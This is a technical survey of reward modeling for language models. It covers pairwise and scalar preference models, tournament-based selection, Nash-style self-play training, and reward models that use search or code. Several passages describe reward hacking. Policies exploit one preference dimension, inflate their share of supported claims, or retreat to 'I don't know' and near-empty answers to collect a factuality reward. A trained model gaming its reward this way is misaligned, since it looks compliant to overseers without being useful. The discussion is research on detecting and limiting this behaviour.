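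One way to estimate the preferences is to treat each pair separately and use the share of its n votes that went to A. The other is to estimate one score per response from all K − 1 comparisons in which it appears, and then subtract the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is no more than

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}}_{\text{each pair separately}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}}_{\text{one score per response}}.$$

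Suppose each pair has 100 votes and δ is 0.05. With 10 responses, the bounds are 0.19 for separate pairs and 0.10 for scores. With 100 responses, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio between them grows roughly as the square root of the number of responses, because adding responses gives each score more comparisons to average over, while each separate pair still has only 100 votes.

Formenti and colleagues give this as a reason general preference models may be easier for a policy to exploit, since larger errors leave more to exploit. But the calculation only compares upper bounds on the error, and a higher bound doesn't prove that the error itself is larger.

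It also applies to a method that estimates each pair separately, so votes on A and B don't affect the estimate for A and C. In a trained embedding, every comparison involving A changes the vector used in all of A's comparisons, as well as the backbone that computes the vectors of all other responses. For 100 responses, the separate method must estimate 4,950 probabilities, while scores require 100 numbers and a two-coordinate embedding requires 200. The amount of data an embedding needs is therefore probably much closer to what a scorer needs, though the calculation gives no bound for it.

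The comparison also assumes that a single score describes the preferences correctly. If it doesn't, the scores will still contain errors no matter how many votes the annotators cast, while the separate estimates will keep getting closer to the truth.

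## How is each kind of output used to pick and train responses, and at what cost?

Best-of-n is simple when the reward model outputs scores, because developers just pick the response with the highest score. If it outputs pairwise probabilities, they first have to decide which pairs to compare, and that decision largely determines how much compute is needed.

### The cost of picking one of 16 responses

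Suppose a policy generates 16 responses of 500 tokens each to a 500-token prompt. A scorer, whether trained on comparisons or ratings, processes the prompt with one response at a time, for a total of 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 tokens. A preference embedding model processes the same 16,000 tokens and then compares all 120 pairs with vector products, which take almost no time. A joint pairwise model processes 1,500 tokens per comparison, so judging all 120 pairs in both orders to cancel position bias takes 240 passes and 360,000 tokens.

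A knockout tournament avoids most of those comparisons. The responses meet in pairs, and only the winners advance. Sixteen responses need 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 matches, or 45,000 tokens if each pair is judged in both orders. The matches within a round can run at the same time, so the tournament takes four steps. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* instead compares each new response with the best one so far. This also takes 15 matches, but they must run one after another.

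Every input begins with the same prompt, and in a decoder the prompt's internal vectors don't depend on the text after it. Software can therefore compute them once and cache them for reuse. A joint model can also cache the vectors for the prompt and the first response together, then reuse them for each response it compares with the first.

| Design | Passes | Tokens, no caching | Prompt cached | Prompt and first response cached |
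|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 16 | 16,000 | 8,500 | – |
| Preference embedding | 16 | 16,000 | 8,500 | – |
| Joint model, all pairs | 240 | 360,000 | 240,500 | 128,500 |
| Joint model, knockout | 30 | 45,000 | 30,500 | 23,500 |

Even with full caching, the knockout takes about 2.8 times as much compute as scoring, and comparing all pairs takes about 15 times as much. An encoder such as PairRM can't use this kind of caching because its vectors for the prompt depend on the responses.

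Token counts are a fair way to compare computation only between models of the same size. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, so running it on all 360,000 tokens takes about as much computation as running an 8-billion-parameter scorer on 16,000. A generative reward model takes more computation because it also writes text. At 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, the knockout would add 15,000 generated tokens, nearly twice as many as the 16 responses contain.

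### What a knockout tournament loses

One wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. Suppose the best of the 16 beats any other with probability 0.9, and the judge's errors are independent. It wins the required four matches in a row 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If the judge instead compares every pair, and the other 15 are as good as one another, the best response gets the most wins more than 90% of the time.

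Measured losses are much smaller. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested its generative judges on mathematics problems with eight candidate solutions each. Picking the winner of a knockout tournament gave the correct answer 88.2% of the time with the 7B judge and 90.0% with the 32B judge. Elo ratings, a system from chess that resembles the Bradley-Terry model, gave 88.5% and 90.3% but required more comparisons. When the judges voted eight times on each match, the gaps shrank to 0.1 percentage points. The losses are probably small because several of the eight solutions are often correct, so the tournament can eliminate one correct solution and still return another.

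Liu adapted the tournament to problems with a definite answer. Solutions with the same final answer are never paired, since comparing them can't change the result, and if the judge finds both solutions in a match wrong, both drop out. With 16, 32 or 64 solutions from three different policies, this method averaged 73.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.4% for choosing the most common answer and 66.3% for the best competing reward model. The judge's written reasoning probably matters more than the tournament, since a joint model that gave no reasoning had the lowest average, 62.4%.

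*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also reports that the early loss of a strong candidate is rarely a problem in practice. It matters more when developers need a full ranking for training. In a random draw of 16 responses, the second-best meets the best before the final 7 times in 15, and then ranks too low even if the judge is perfect. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that random pairing lowered ranking accuracy for this reason. Its method first compares every response with one reference response and uses the results to seed the draw, so that strong candidates meet late. This roughly doubles the number of matches, but the ranking was nearly as accurate as one based on comparing every pair.

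Developers can also repeat matches to reduce random errors. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) analyzes a knockout that finds an item within ε of the best of n items with probability 1 − δ. It uses on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons, and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Repetition doesn't help when a judge consistently prefers the wrong response.

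### How a score enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a scorer looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x and π_ref is the policy before training. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the penalty for drifting from that policy, and a larger τ makes it stronger.

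Each update raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds a baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so a Bradley-Terry scorer's arbitrary zero point does not affect them.

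Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble when the responses are about equally good. Scores of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, even if the small differences are only noise. While developing ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score agents' travel plans and similar tasks. The scores bunched together as the policy improved, and repeated scores of one response varied about as much as the scores of different responses, so they switched to comparisons.

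### Turning comparisons into rewards

The simplest way to train on a pairwise verdict is to use it as a label for direct preference optimization, which needs no reward. *Reward Reasoning Model* did this with 80,000 prompts. Its 7B policy scored 18.3 on Arena-Hard before training, 55.4 after training on the 32B judge's labels, and 51.9 after training on GPT-4o's.

GRPO needs a number for each response, which developers can calculate from matches within the group. The most direct choice is the win rate, a response's average result against the others. *ArenaFlow* (2026) runs a seeded knockout, ranks the N responses with 0 for the best, and gives each a reward of 1 − rank/(N − 1). For reinforcement learning, *Reward Reasoning Model* matches each of eight responses against four random opponents and computes Elo ratings from the results. At this group size, that takes 32 matches, four more than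 comparing every pair once.

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each new response with only the best, the median and the worst so far. For 16 responses, this takes about 42 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. A raw win rate would be misleading because it depends on which opponents a response faced, so they fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results and rescale them to between 0 and 1.

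All these methods reduce the comparisons to one number per response. In a perfect Condorcet cycle, each response wins half its matches on average, so all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### A fixed opponent or a game

A more general approach is to define success as a probability of winning against another policy. If π′ is the opponent, the reward for a response is

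$$P(y \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

Comparing each response with a fixed opponent, such as the policy before training, again gives it a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. But the result depends on the opponent. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the opponent always answers A, the best reply is always C, even though C loses to B.

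Munos and colleagues instead let the opponent adapt. Their *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game between two policies whose winning probabilities sum to 1. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee winning more than half the time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the Condorcet example, this policy answers A, B and C a third of the time each.

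The paper's main example describes a population whose preferences form a cycle. With one choice of numbers, 65% of people choose B over A, 67.5% choose A over C, and 67.5% choose C over B. A has a slightly higher average win rate than the others, so a policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry score always answers A, although most people prefer B to A. The Nash policy answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A small shift in the population changes the Nash policy's percentages slightly, but it can switch the score-maximizing policy from one response to another.

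The example makes scalar training look worse than it is because it omits the penalty for moving away from the original policy. If that policy gave the three answers equally often and τ were 0.1, training on the score would produce a policy that gave them about 45%, 23% and 32% of the time. This policy still differs from the Nash solution, but it gives all three answers instead of only one.

Munos and colleagues also point out that the two objectives can favor different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose one policy's responses always score 2, while another's score 0 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3. The second has the higher average, 2.4, but people prefer the first policy's response about 62% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether a few outstanding answers make up for many mediocre ones. A win rate barely reflects how much better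 the winning response is, so the game isn't automatically the better objective.

### Nash learning from human feedback

To keep the policy close to the original, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for each player:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it in two steps per round. It first mixes the current policy with the original one, and then shifts probability toward responses that beat the mixture:

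$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big),$$

where η is the step size. With suitable steps, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing dozens of language models to average them is impractical.

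A language model can't update the probability of every possible response, so the practical version samples. The current policy writes y, the opponent writes y′, and a joint model compares them. The update is

$$\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\Big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big).$$

A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of 0.2 before the penalty, and one with a 40% chance gets −0.1. Each update needs only one comparison per sampled pair, which avoids the heavy computation of comparing all pairs.

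The opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the original policy, with weight β on the original. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays against the fixed original. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) suggests that a value in between may help keep the opponent's responses close to the kind of data the preference model was trained on.

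In a summarization experiment with PaLM 2 as the judge, small values of β did best. The policy trained with β = 0.125 beat the self-play policy 59% of the time and the fixed-opponent policy 84% of the time. Even against the opponent it was trained on, the fixed-opponent policy won only 94% of comparisons, while the self-play policy won 98%, possibly because a policy that nearly always wins gets little further signal from a weak opponent. The β = 0.125 policy also beat one trained on a scalar reward 60% of the time, but Munos and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the two reward models may differ in quality.

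### Self-play preference optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the equilibrium of the same game without the penalty. Their algorithm, SPPO, starts from a classic rule in which a policy repeatedly plays against itself:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

In the earlier Condorcet cycle with two-to-one preferences, a policy might answer A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 43% and C 57%. One update with η = 1 changes the probabilities to 59.9%, 18.7% and 21.4%. As C becomes more common, A starts to lose and B starts to win, so the policy keeps moving around the equilibrium. The paper's theorem is therefore about the average policy, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks as 1/√T.

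SPPO turns the rule into a regression problem. Taking logarithms shows by how much each response's log-probability should change, and training minimizes the squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here P̂ is the average win probability against a sample of the policy's own responses. The ½ replaces a normalizing term that takes a lot of computation, and this substitution is exact only under a simplified model of preferences. The loss explicitly raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, whereas direct preference optimization only widens the gap between them.

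Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. A response with a 70% win rate then has a target log-ratio of 200, meaning that its probability should grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰. Few updates could come near that target, so in practice the loss mostly pushes a response's probability up or down in proportion to its win rate minus one half, much like Nash learning's update.

In each of three rounds, the policy wrote five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, PairRM compared the five with each other, and training used the best and the worst. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 28.5% for a 7B Mistral model and from 22.9% to 38.8% for an 8B Llama 3 model. With repeated direct preference optimization on PairRM's labels, the Mistral model reached 24.2% in the second round but fell to 22.3% in the third. Estimating win rates from two responses instead of five hardly changed the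 Mistral model's final result (28.3%), although PairRM still selected those two from five. The experiments used only the latest policy after three rounds, so they don't test the theorem about averages.

*S-SPPO* (2026) objects that SPPO's preference margins are uncalibrated, and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

The same game can also replace ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) treats the N sampled responses as the possible moves, computes the equilibrium and draws the answer from it. This requires on the order of N² preferences. For the 16 responses in the token-count example, a joint model would have to process up to 360,000 tokens, and an embedding model only 16,000.

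### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, connect preference embeddings to GRPO. They use a General Preference Model with three pairs of coordinates, which they call dimensions. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and the frozen model computes a vector for each. Their method, GPRL, then compares every response with the other seven separately in each dimension l and averages the results to get ŝ_l(i). The advantage is

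$$A_i = \sum_{l=1}^{3} \lambda_l(x)\,\frac{\hat s_l(i) - \text{mean}(\hat s_l)}{\text{standard deviation}(\hat s_l)},$$

where λ_l(x) is the scale that the preference model assigns to dimension l for this prompt. The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO.

Normalizing each dimension separately prevents one with large differences from dominating, but it also changes the preferences. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and A scores +0.5 against B on one dimension and −0.05 on another with the same scale. The preference model favors A, with a total of 0.45. After normalization, A's values are +1 and −1, so its advantage is zero. GPRL has amplified the small difference, which may have been noise.

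A controller also checks whether the policy is exploiting one dimension. It tracks each dimension's share of the variance among responses and measures the divergence of these shares from their starting values. If all three start at one third and one grows to 0.6 while the others each fall to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.15. When the divergence exceeds a set threshold, the controller lowers the weight of the growing dimension, raises the others and increases the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

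The table compares GPRL with GRPO using a Bradley-Terry scorer. Both runs started from the 8B Llama 3 chat model and used 8B reward models trained on the same Skywork data.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average length | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a scorer | 41.9 | 1,893 | 0.8 | 7.69 | 35.4 |
| GPRL | 56.5 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 8.33 | 38.0 |

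The AlpacaEval gain is large, and it came with shorter responses, unlike the gains from earlier training on preference embeddings. But the ability to represent cycles probably doesn't explain the gain, since GPRL averages each response's results over the group, and each response's results in a perfect cycle average to zero. With a single dimension, which can already represent a cycle, GPRL scored 44.2%, only 2.3 points above the scorer.

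Normalizing all three dimensions together instead of separately lowered performance by about 4 points and made responses longer. Turning the controller off lowered performance by 3.7 points after three passes over the data and 8.7 after five. Neither effect accounts for the whole gain over a single dimension. In the original experiments with the General Preference Model, the number of coordinates hardly affected accuracy, so it's unclear why it matters so much here.

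Umer and colleagues argue that their method can reject a policy that improves one quality at the expense of the others, while a scalar reward can't. Their proof assumes that the scalar reward already rates the exploiting policy higher, so it doesn't rule out that a well-weighted score could reject the policy too. A regression reward model with several outputs, such as HelpSteer2's five attributes, could also use separate normalization and the controller, but none of the paper's five baselines does this. The experiments cover one starting policy and one set of reward-model data.

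### What recent training pipelines use

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs tests. Umer and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example. If all the responses in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the check gives no training signal. Zhou and colleagues, some of them at Mistral AI, trained an 8B Ministral model with checks when the results within a group differed, and had a language model compare the written solutions when they didn't. This improved results on mathematics and coding benchmarks by an average of 7.6% over checks alone and made training 27% to 41% faster.

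Tasks without checkable answers still need some kind of preference model. For travel planning and research reports, Alibaba's ArenaRL uses seeded tournaments judged by a language model.

*T-pro 2.0* (2025) trains a scalar reward model, built from Qwen3-32B with a regression head, for the Russian-language model of the same name. The training data comes from knockout tournaments between responses, with inferred results added. If A beat B and B beat C, A counts as better than C. This assumes that the judge's preferences contain no cycles, but the compute-heavy comparisons happen only once, while the data is being collected.

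## How can a reward model look things up or run code before it scores?

All the reward models described so far judge a response using only their input and their weights. That isn't enough when the quality of a response depends on a fact the model never learned, such as the date of a recent election, or on a long calculation. An 8B Llama backbone passes each token through only 32 layers, while a short program can repeat a loop a million times, so a single pass can't reliably predict what the program will print.

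A tool-augmented reward model can call a search engine, a code interpreter or another program, and it uses the result in its judgment.

### The tool loop

Suppose a prompt asks what the weather was like in New York on June 24, 2023, and the response is "sunny". The reward model reads both and writes a short note on whether a tool would help. If so, it writes a call that names a weather service and gives the city and date as arguments. The software that runs the model recognizes the call, pauses the model, sends the request and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and can either make another call or explain what it found and give a score.

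With tools, the reward model's score becomes r(x, y, c) instead of r(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is the record of notes, tool calls and results. The model reads the tool's output as ordinary tokens, so the output can affect the hidden state used for scoring without changing the weights.

The model has to write text to call a tool, so most of these designs are also generative reward models. The final score can still come from a scalar head.

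### Themis

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) presents Themis, a complete early example of a reward model that uses tools. Themis is built on Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and has seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Wikipedia search and Google Search.

The dataset has 13,604 comparisons for training and 1,469 for testing. Many of the source datasets contained only correct answers, so GPT-4 wrote plausible wrong ones. GPT-4 also chose the tool calls, people ran them, and GPT-4 then wrote the reasoning that followed from the results. Li and colleagues discarded records with badly formatted calls, errors in the results or more than three steps.

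Training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with the usual language-model loss on the text that precedes the score:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) + L_{\text{calls}} + L_{\text{results}} + L_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

Each L measures how badly the model predicts the tokens in that part of the record. Without these three terms, Themis becomes an ordinary scorer trained on comparisons. The table compares Themis with such a scorer, built on the same backbone and trained on the same comparisons. The last category requires both the calendar and the weather service.

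| Tool | Scorer without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Code interpreter | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google Search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Calendar and weather | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| All pairs | 75.6 | 93.3 |

The translator questions make up 300 of the 1,469 test pairs but account for about two thirds of the overall gain of 17.7 points. The scorer without tools got only 34% of them right, far below chance, so something about the wrong answers probably raised their scores.

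Some of the perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. The correct answers to the weather questions came from the same weather service that Themis calls, so it only has to read the result correctly. The code interpreter runs test cases that come with each problem, and the wrong answers are programs that fail those tests.

Google Search is the most realistic category, because its labels record which of two long answers people preferred. Themis judged ten fewer of the 134 pairs correctly than the scorer did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of sources in the data, which overlap with other categories. When they trained a separate model for each tool, Themis led by 76.1% to 65.1%. On a larger test of about 2,400 pairs from the same source, it led by 69.5% to 66.7%, so search seems to help a little with such questions.

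The written reasoning matters most when one tool call depends on another. Accuracy on the combined calendar and weather questions fell from 99.3% to 68.7% when the model was not trained on the reasoning.

Li and colleagues also checked whether Themis uses the tool's results. They took pairs it had judged correctly and changed what the tool returned, for example from "sunny" to "raining", which made the previously correct answer wrong. Accuracy measured against the altered results fell only slightly, so Themis's scores depend on what the tool returns.

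Outside its own data, the evidence for Themis is weaker. On 150 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, it was right 55.0% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the scorer. After further training on 500 examples, the figures were 70.0% and 65.8%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Themis's accuracy on four other datasets was between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than chance. Themis's code tool needs ready-made unit tests, which ordinary preference data lacks, and Findeis and colleagues say mistakes in their own setup may also have contributed to the low accuracy.

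### Checking facts against documents

The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into claims, search for evidence on each one and count how many claims the evidence supports. Checking an answer with 30 claims this way takes at least 30 searches.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by checking only the points on which two responses disagree. If two biographies differ only in the year of birth, one search may be enough. The system, RewardAgent, prompts a language model to list the differences, write search queries, gather evidence and score each response 0 or 1 for accuracy. The evidence can come from Google or from the language model's own memory.

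RewardAgent adds the results of its checks to the score of ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{ArmoRM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i} a_i(x, y),$$

where each aᵢ is the result of one check, between 0 and 1. A language model called the router reads the prompt and decides which checks to run. In Nadaf's rough measurements, ArmoRM's average gap between chosen and rejected responses was 0.10 or less. A difference of a whole point on a check will therefore usually decide the ranking, leaving ArmoRM to decide when the checks come out equal.

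The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks that include factual mistakes.

| System | RM-Bench chat, normal | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini, from memory | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini, with search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B, from memory | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
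| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B, with search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 |

Both versions of RewardAgent improved on ArmoRM, but live search lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant text. Most of the improvement therefore comes from isolating the differences and judging them one by one. Replacing this procedure with a direct score from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 52.9%.

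### A reward of zero for any error

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use retrieved documents to train a policy with reinforcement learning. A language model with 32 billion parameters reads the prompt, the response and eight passages from web pages. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction between the response and the passages, and 1 otherwise. The reward uses no preference data, and the checking model needs no special training.

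The reward is binary because a policy can inflate the percentage of its claims that are correct. If a response makes nine true claims and one false one, adding ten trivial true claims raises the percentage from 90% to 95% without correcting the error, but the binary reward stays at 0.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and with two alternatives: a language model's rating of overall quality, and VeriScore, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The table shows the share of false claims in long answers, the share of wrong short answers, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures general quality.

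| Reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Training on the quality rating made long answers less accurate. When Chen and colleagues corrected the only factual error in one response, the rating rose by just 0.1 on its ten-point scale. The two retrieval-based rewards reduced false claims by similar amounts, but only the binary one avoided a large drop in general quality.

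The policy became more accurate mainly by leaving things out. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know", which earns the full reward because it contradicts no document. It gave this answer to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. It gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, but was as accurate as before training when it had to guess.

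An empty answer would also earn the full reward. The penalty for moving away from the original policy keeps the policy from giving empty answers. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the policy gave very short, uninformative answers.

### Answers that must follow a supplied document

Some prompts come with a document, such as a contract to summarize. The reward model then doesn't need to search for evidence, but checking only for contradictions is too lenient. A summary that adds a true statement about contract law doesn't contradict the contract, but it misreports what the contract contains. The reward model has to confirm that the document supports every claim, which is closer to what VeriScore measures. Chen and colleagues designed their binary reward to reduce false statements about the world, not departures from a supplied text.

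### Checking instructions with a program

Many instructions are easy for a program to check but hard for a language model. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. One response has 58 O's and follows both rules. The other has 60 but includes some lowercase letters. Qwen3 8B, judging without tools, counted 23 and 20, concluded that both responses had failed, and chose the wrong one, partly because it supposedly had more O's. A judge that wrote a few lines of Python got both counts right.

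RewardAgent writes such programs automatically. A language model extracts the checkable requirements from the prompt, such as a word limit, and writes a Python function that returns 1 if a response meets a requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The final score is the average over all requirements, so a response that meets one of two gets 0.5.

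To test this, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark of 444 pairs in which one response meets every requirement in the prompt and the other breaks at least one. RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini was right 75.5% of the time. When GPT-4o mini scored the responses directly instead of writing programs, accuracy fell to 60.4%. The benchmark includes requirements about content and style that no simple program can check, which limits how well this method can do.

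RewardAgent also labeled a 7B policy's own responses for direct preference optimization. The trained policy scored 58.2 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, compared with 52.7 for a policy trained on ArmoRM's labels. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the policy's score rose from 54.8 to 55.3 after training on RewardAgent's labels but fell to 51.6 after training on ArmoRM's.

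### Unit tests as votes

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If a programming problem comes with good tests, the reward depends only on whether a solution passes them. Most prompts come without good tests, so a language model has to write them, and it can get the expected outputs wrong.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, deal with unreliable tests by generating many of them and letting them vote. If r(i, j) is 1 when solution i passes test j and 0 otherwise, the method returns the solution with the most passes:

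$$\text{best solution} = \arg\max_i \sum_{j=1}^{M} r(i, j).$$

Ma and colleagues trained CodeRM-8B, an 8B Llama model, to write the tests. They took its training examples from a 70B model and kept only the tests that a known correct solution passed and incorrect solutions failed.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and CodeRM-8B wrote 100 tests. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct on three benchmarks.

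| Selection method | HumanEval Plus | MBPP Plus | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6 | 49.2 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM's highest score | 62.2 | 48.4 | 13.1 |
| CodeRM-8B's tests | 72.0 | 66.7 | 15.2 |

On MBPP Plus, the scalar reward model did no better than picking at random, while the tests added 17.5 points. The tests help less when the policy is stronger. For GPT-4o mini's solutions on HumanEval Plus, they raised the result from 83.0% to 86.4%.

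A single test written by CodeRM-8B accepts 11% of incorrect solutions and rejects 39% of correct ones. If these errors were independent, voting would remove nearly all of them, because a correct solution would pass about 61 of 100 tests and an incorrect one about 11. In practice, the combined tests still accept 16% of incorrect solutions and reject 23% of correct ones. The tests must therefore share many mistakes, perhaps because the model misreads a problem the same way each time it writes a test, which adding more tests can't correct.

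As the number of solutions grows, so does the risk that an incorrect one passes the tests. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, generating more solutions eventually lowered the result, which they attribute to incorrect solutions that passed the tests. Better training data helps. In a separate comparison on MBPP Plus, the finished test writer reached 66.3%, against 65.0% for a version trained without removing the tests that let incorrect solutions through.

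### Training a judge to write code

RewardAgent and CodeRM-8B follow a fixed procedure. Xu and colleagues instead trained TIR-Judge to decide when to write code and what the code should check. It can score one response, compare two or choose the best of several. Its training data has about 26,000 examples, from mathematics and programming to ordinary chat and safety.

The judge learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 0 for a wrong verdict. For a right verdict, the reward is 1 if the judge's code ran without errors, it made at most three calls and its output had the right format, and 0.1 otherwise. On chat and safety prompts, the format condition also requires that the judge use no tools, which discourages needless calls. The loss excludes the interpreter's output so that the judge doesn't memorize it. Themis instead trains its reward model to predict the tool's results.

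Training was essential. The table shows how often an 8B Qwen3 model chose the better of two responses on PPE Correctness (whose questions have checkable answers), Peng and colleagues' instruction benchmark, and a code benchmark.

| Judge | PPE Correctness | Instructions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 65.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 8B with an interpreter, no training | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

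The interpreter alone did not improve accuracy on the first benchmark and lowered it by 6 to 9 points on the other two. Part of the trained judge's gain comes from training in judging rather than from code. Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without the interpreter. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that the gain for a judge of mathematical solutions also came from both sources. Its structured checking procedure improved substantially on the base model without tools, and adding Python improved results further.

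### When do tools improve judgments?

Findeis and colleagues tested a single tool-using system on several kinds of task. For each response, a language model first decides whether a fact-checker, a code interpreter or an arithmetic checker would be useful. If none would, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary language-model judge. Otherwise it runs the chosen tools and makes a new judgment using their results. The system used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as judges. Newer models might gain less from help with arithmetic, but they would still need tools to look up facts missing from their training data.

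The largest gains came on 310 pairs of answers to difficult programming problems. Each pair had a correct reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges without tools usually chose the failed attempt, perhaps because its style resembled their own. GPT-4o with a detailed prompt chose correctly 38% of the time without the tools and 72% with them.

For long factual answers, the benefit of tools depended on the judge's prompt. Findeis and colleagues generated 100 pairs of answers and inserted one to three mistakes into one answer in each pair. With a simple prompt, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt that had it write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without search, and the tools added only two points. Human annotators were right 77% of the time when they didn't declare a tie.

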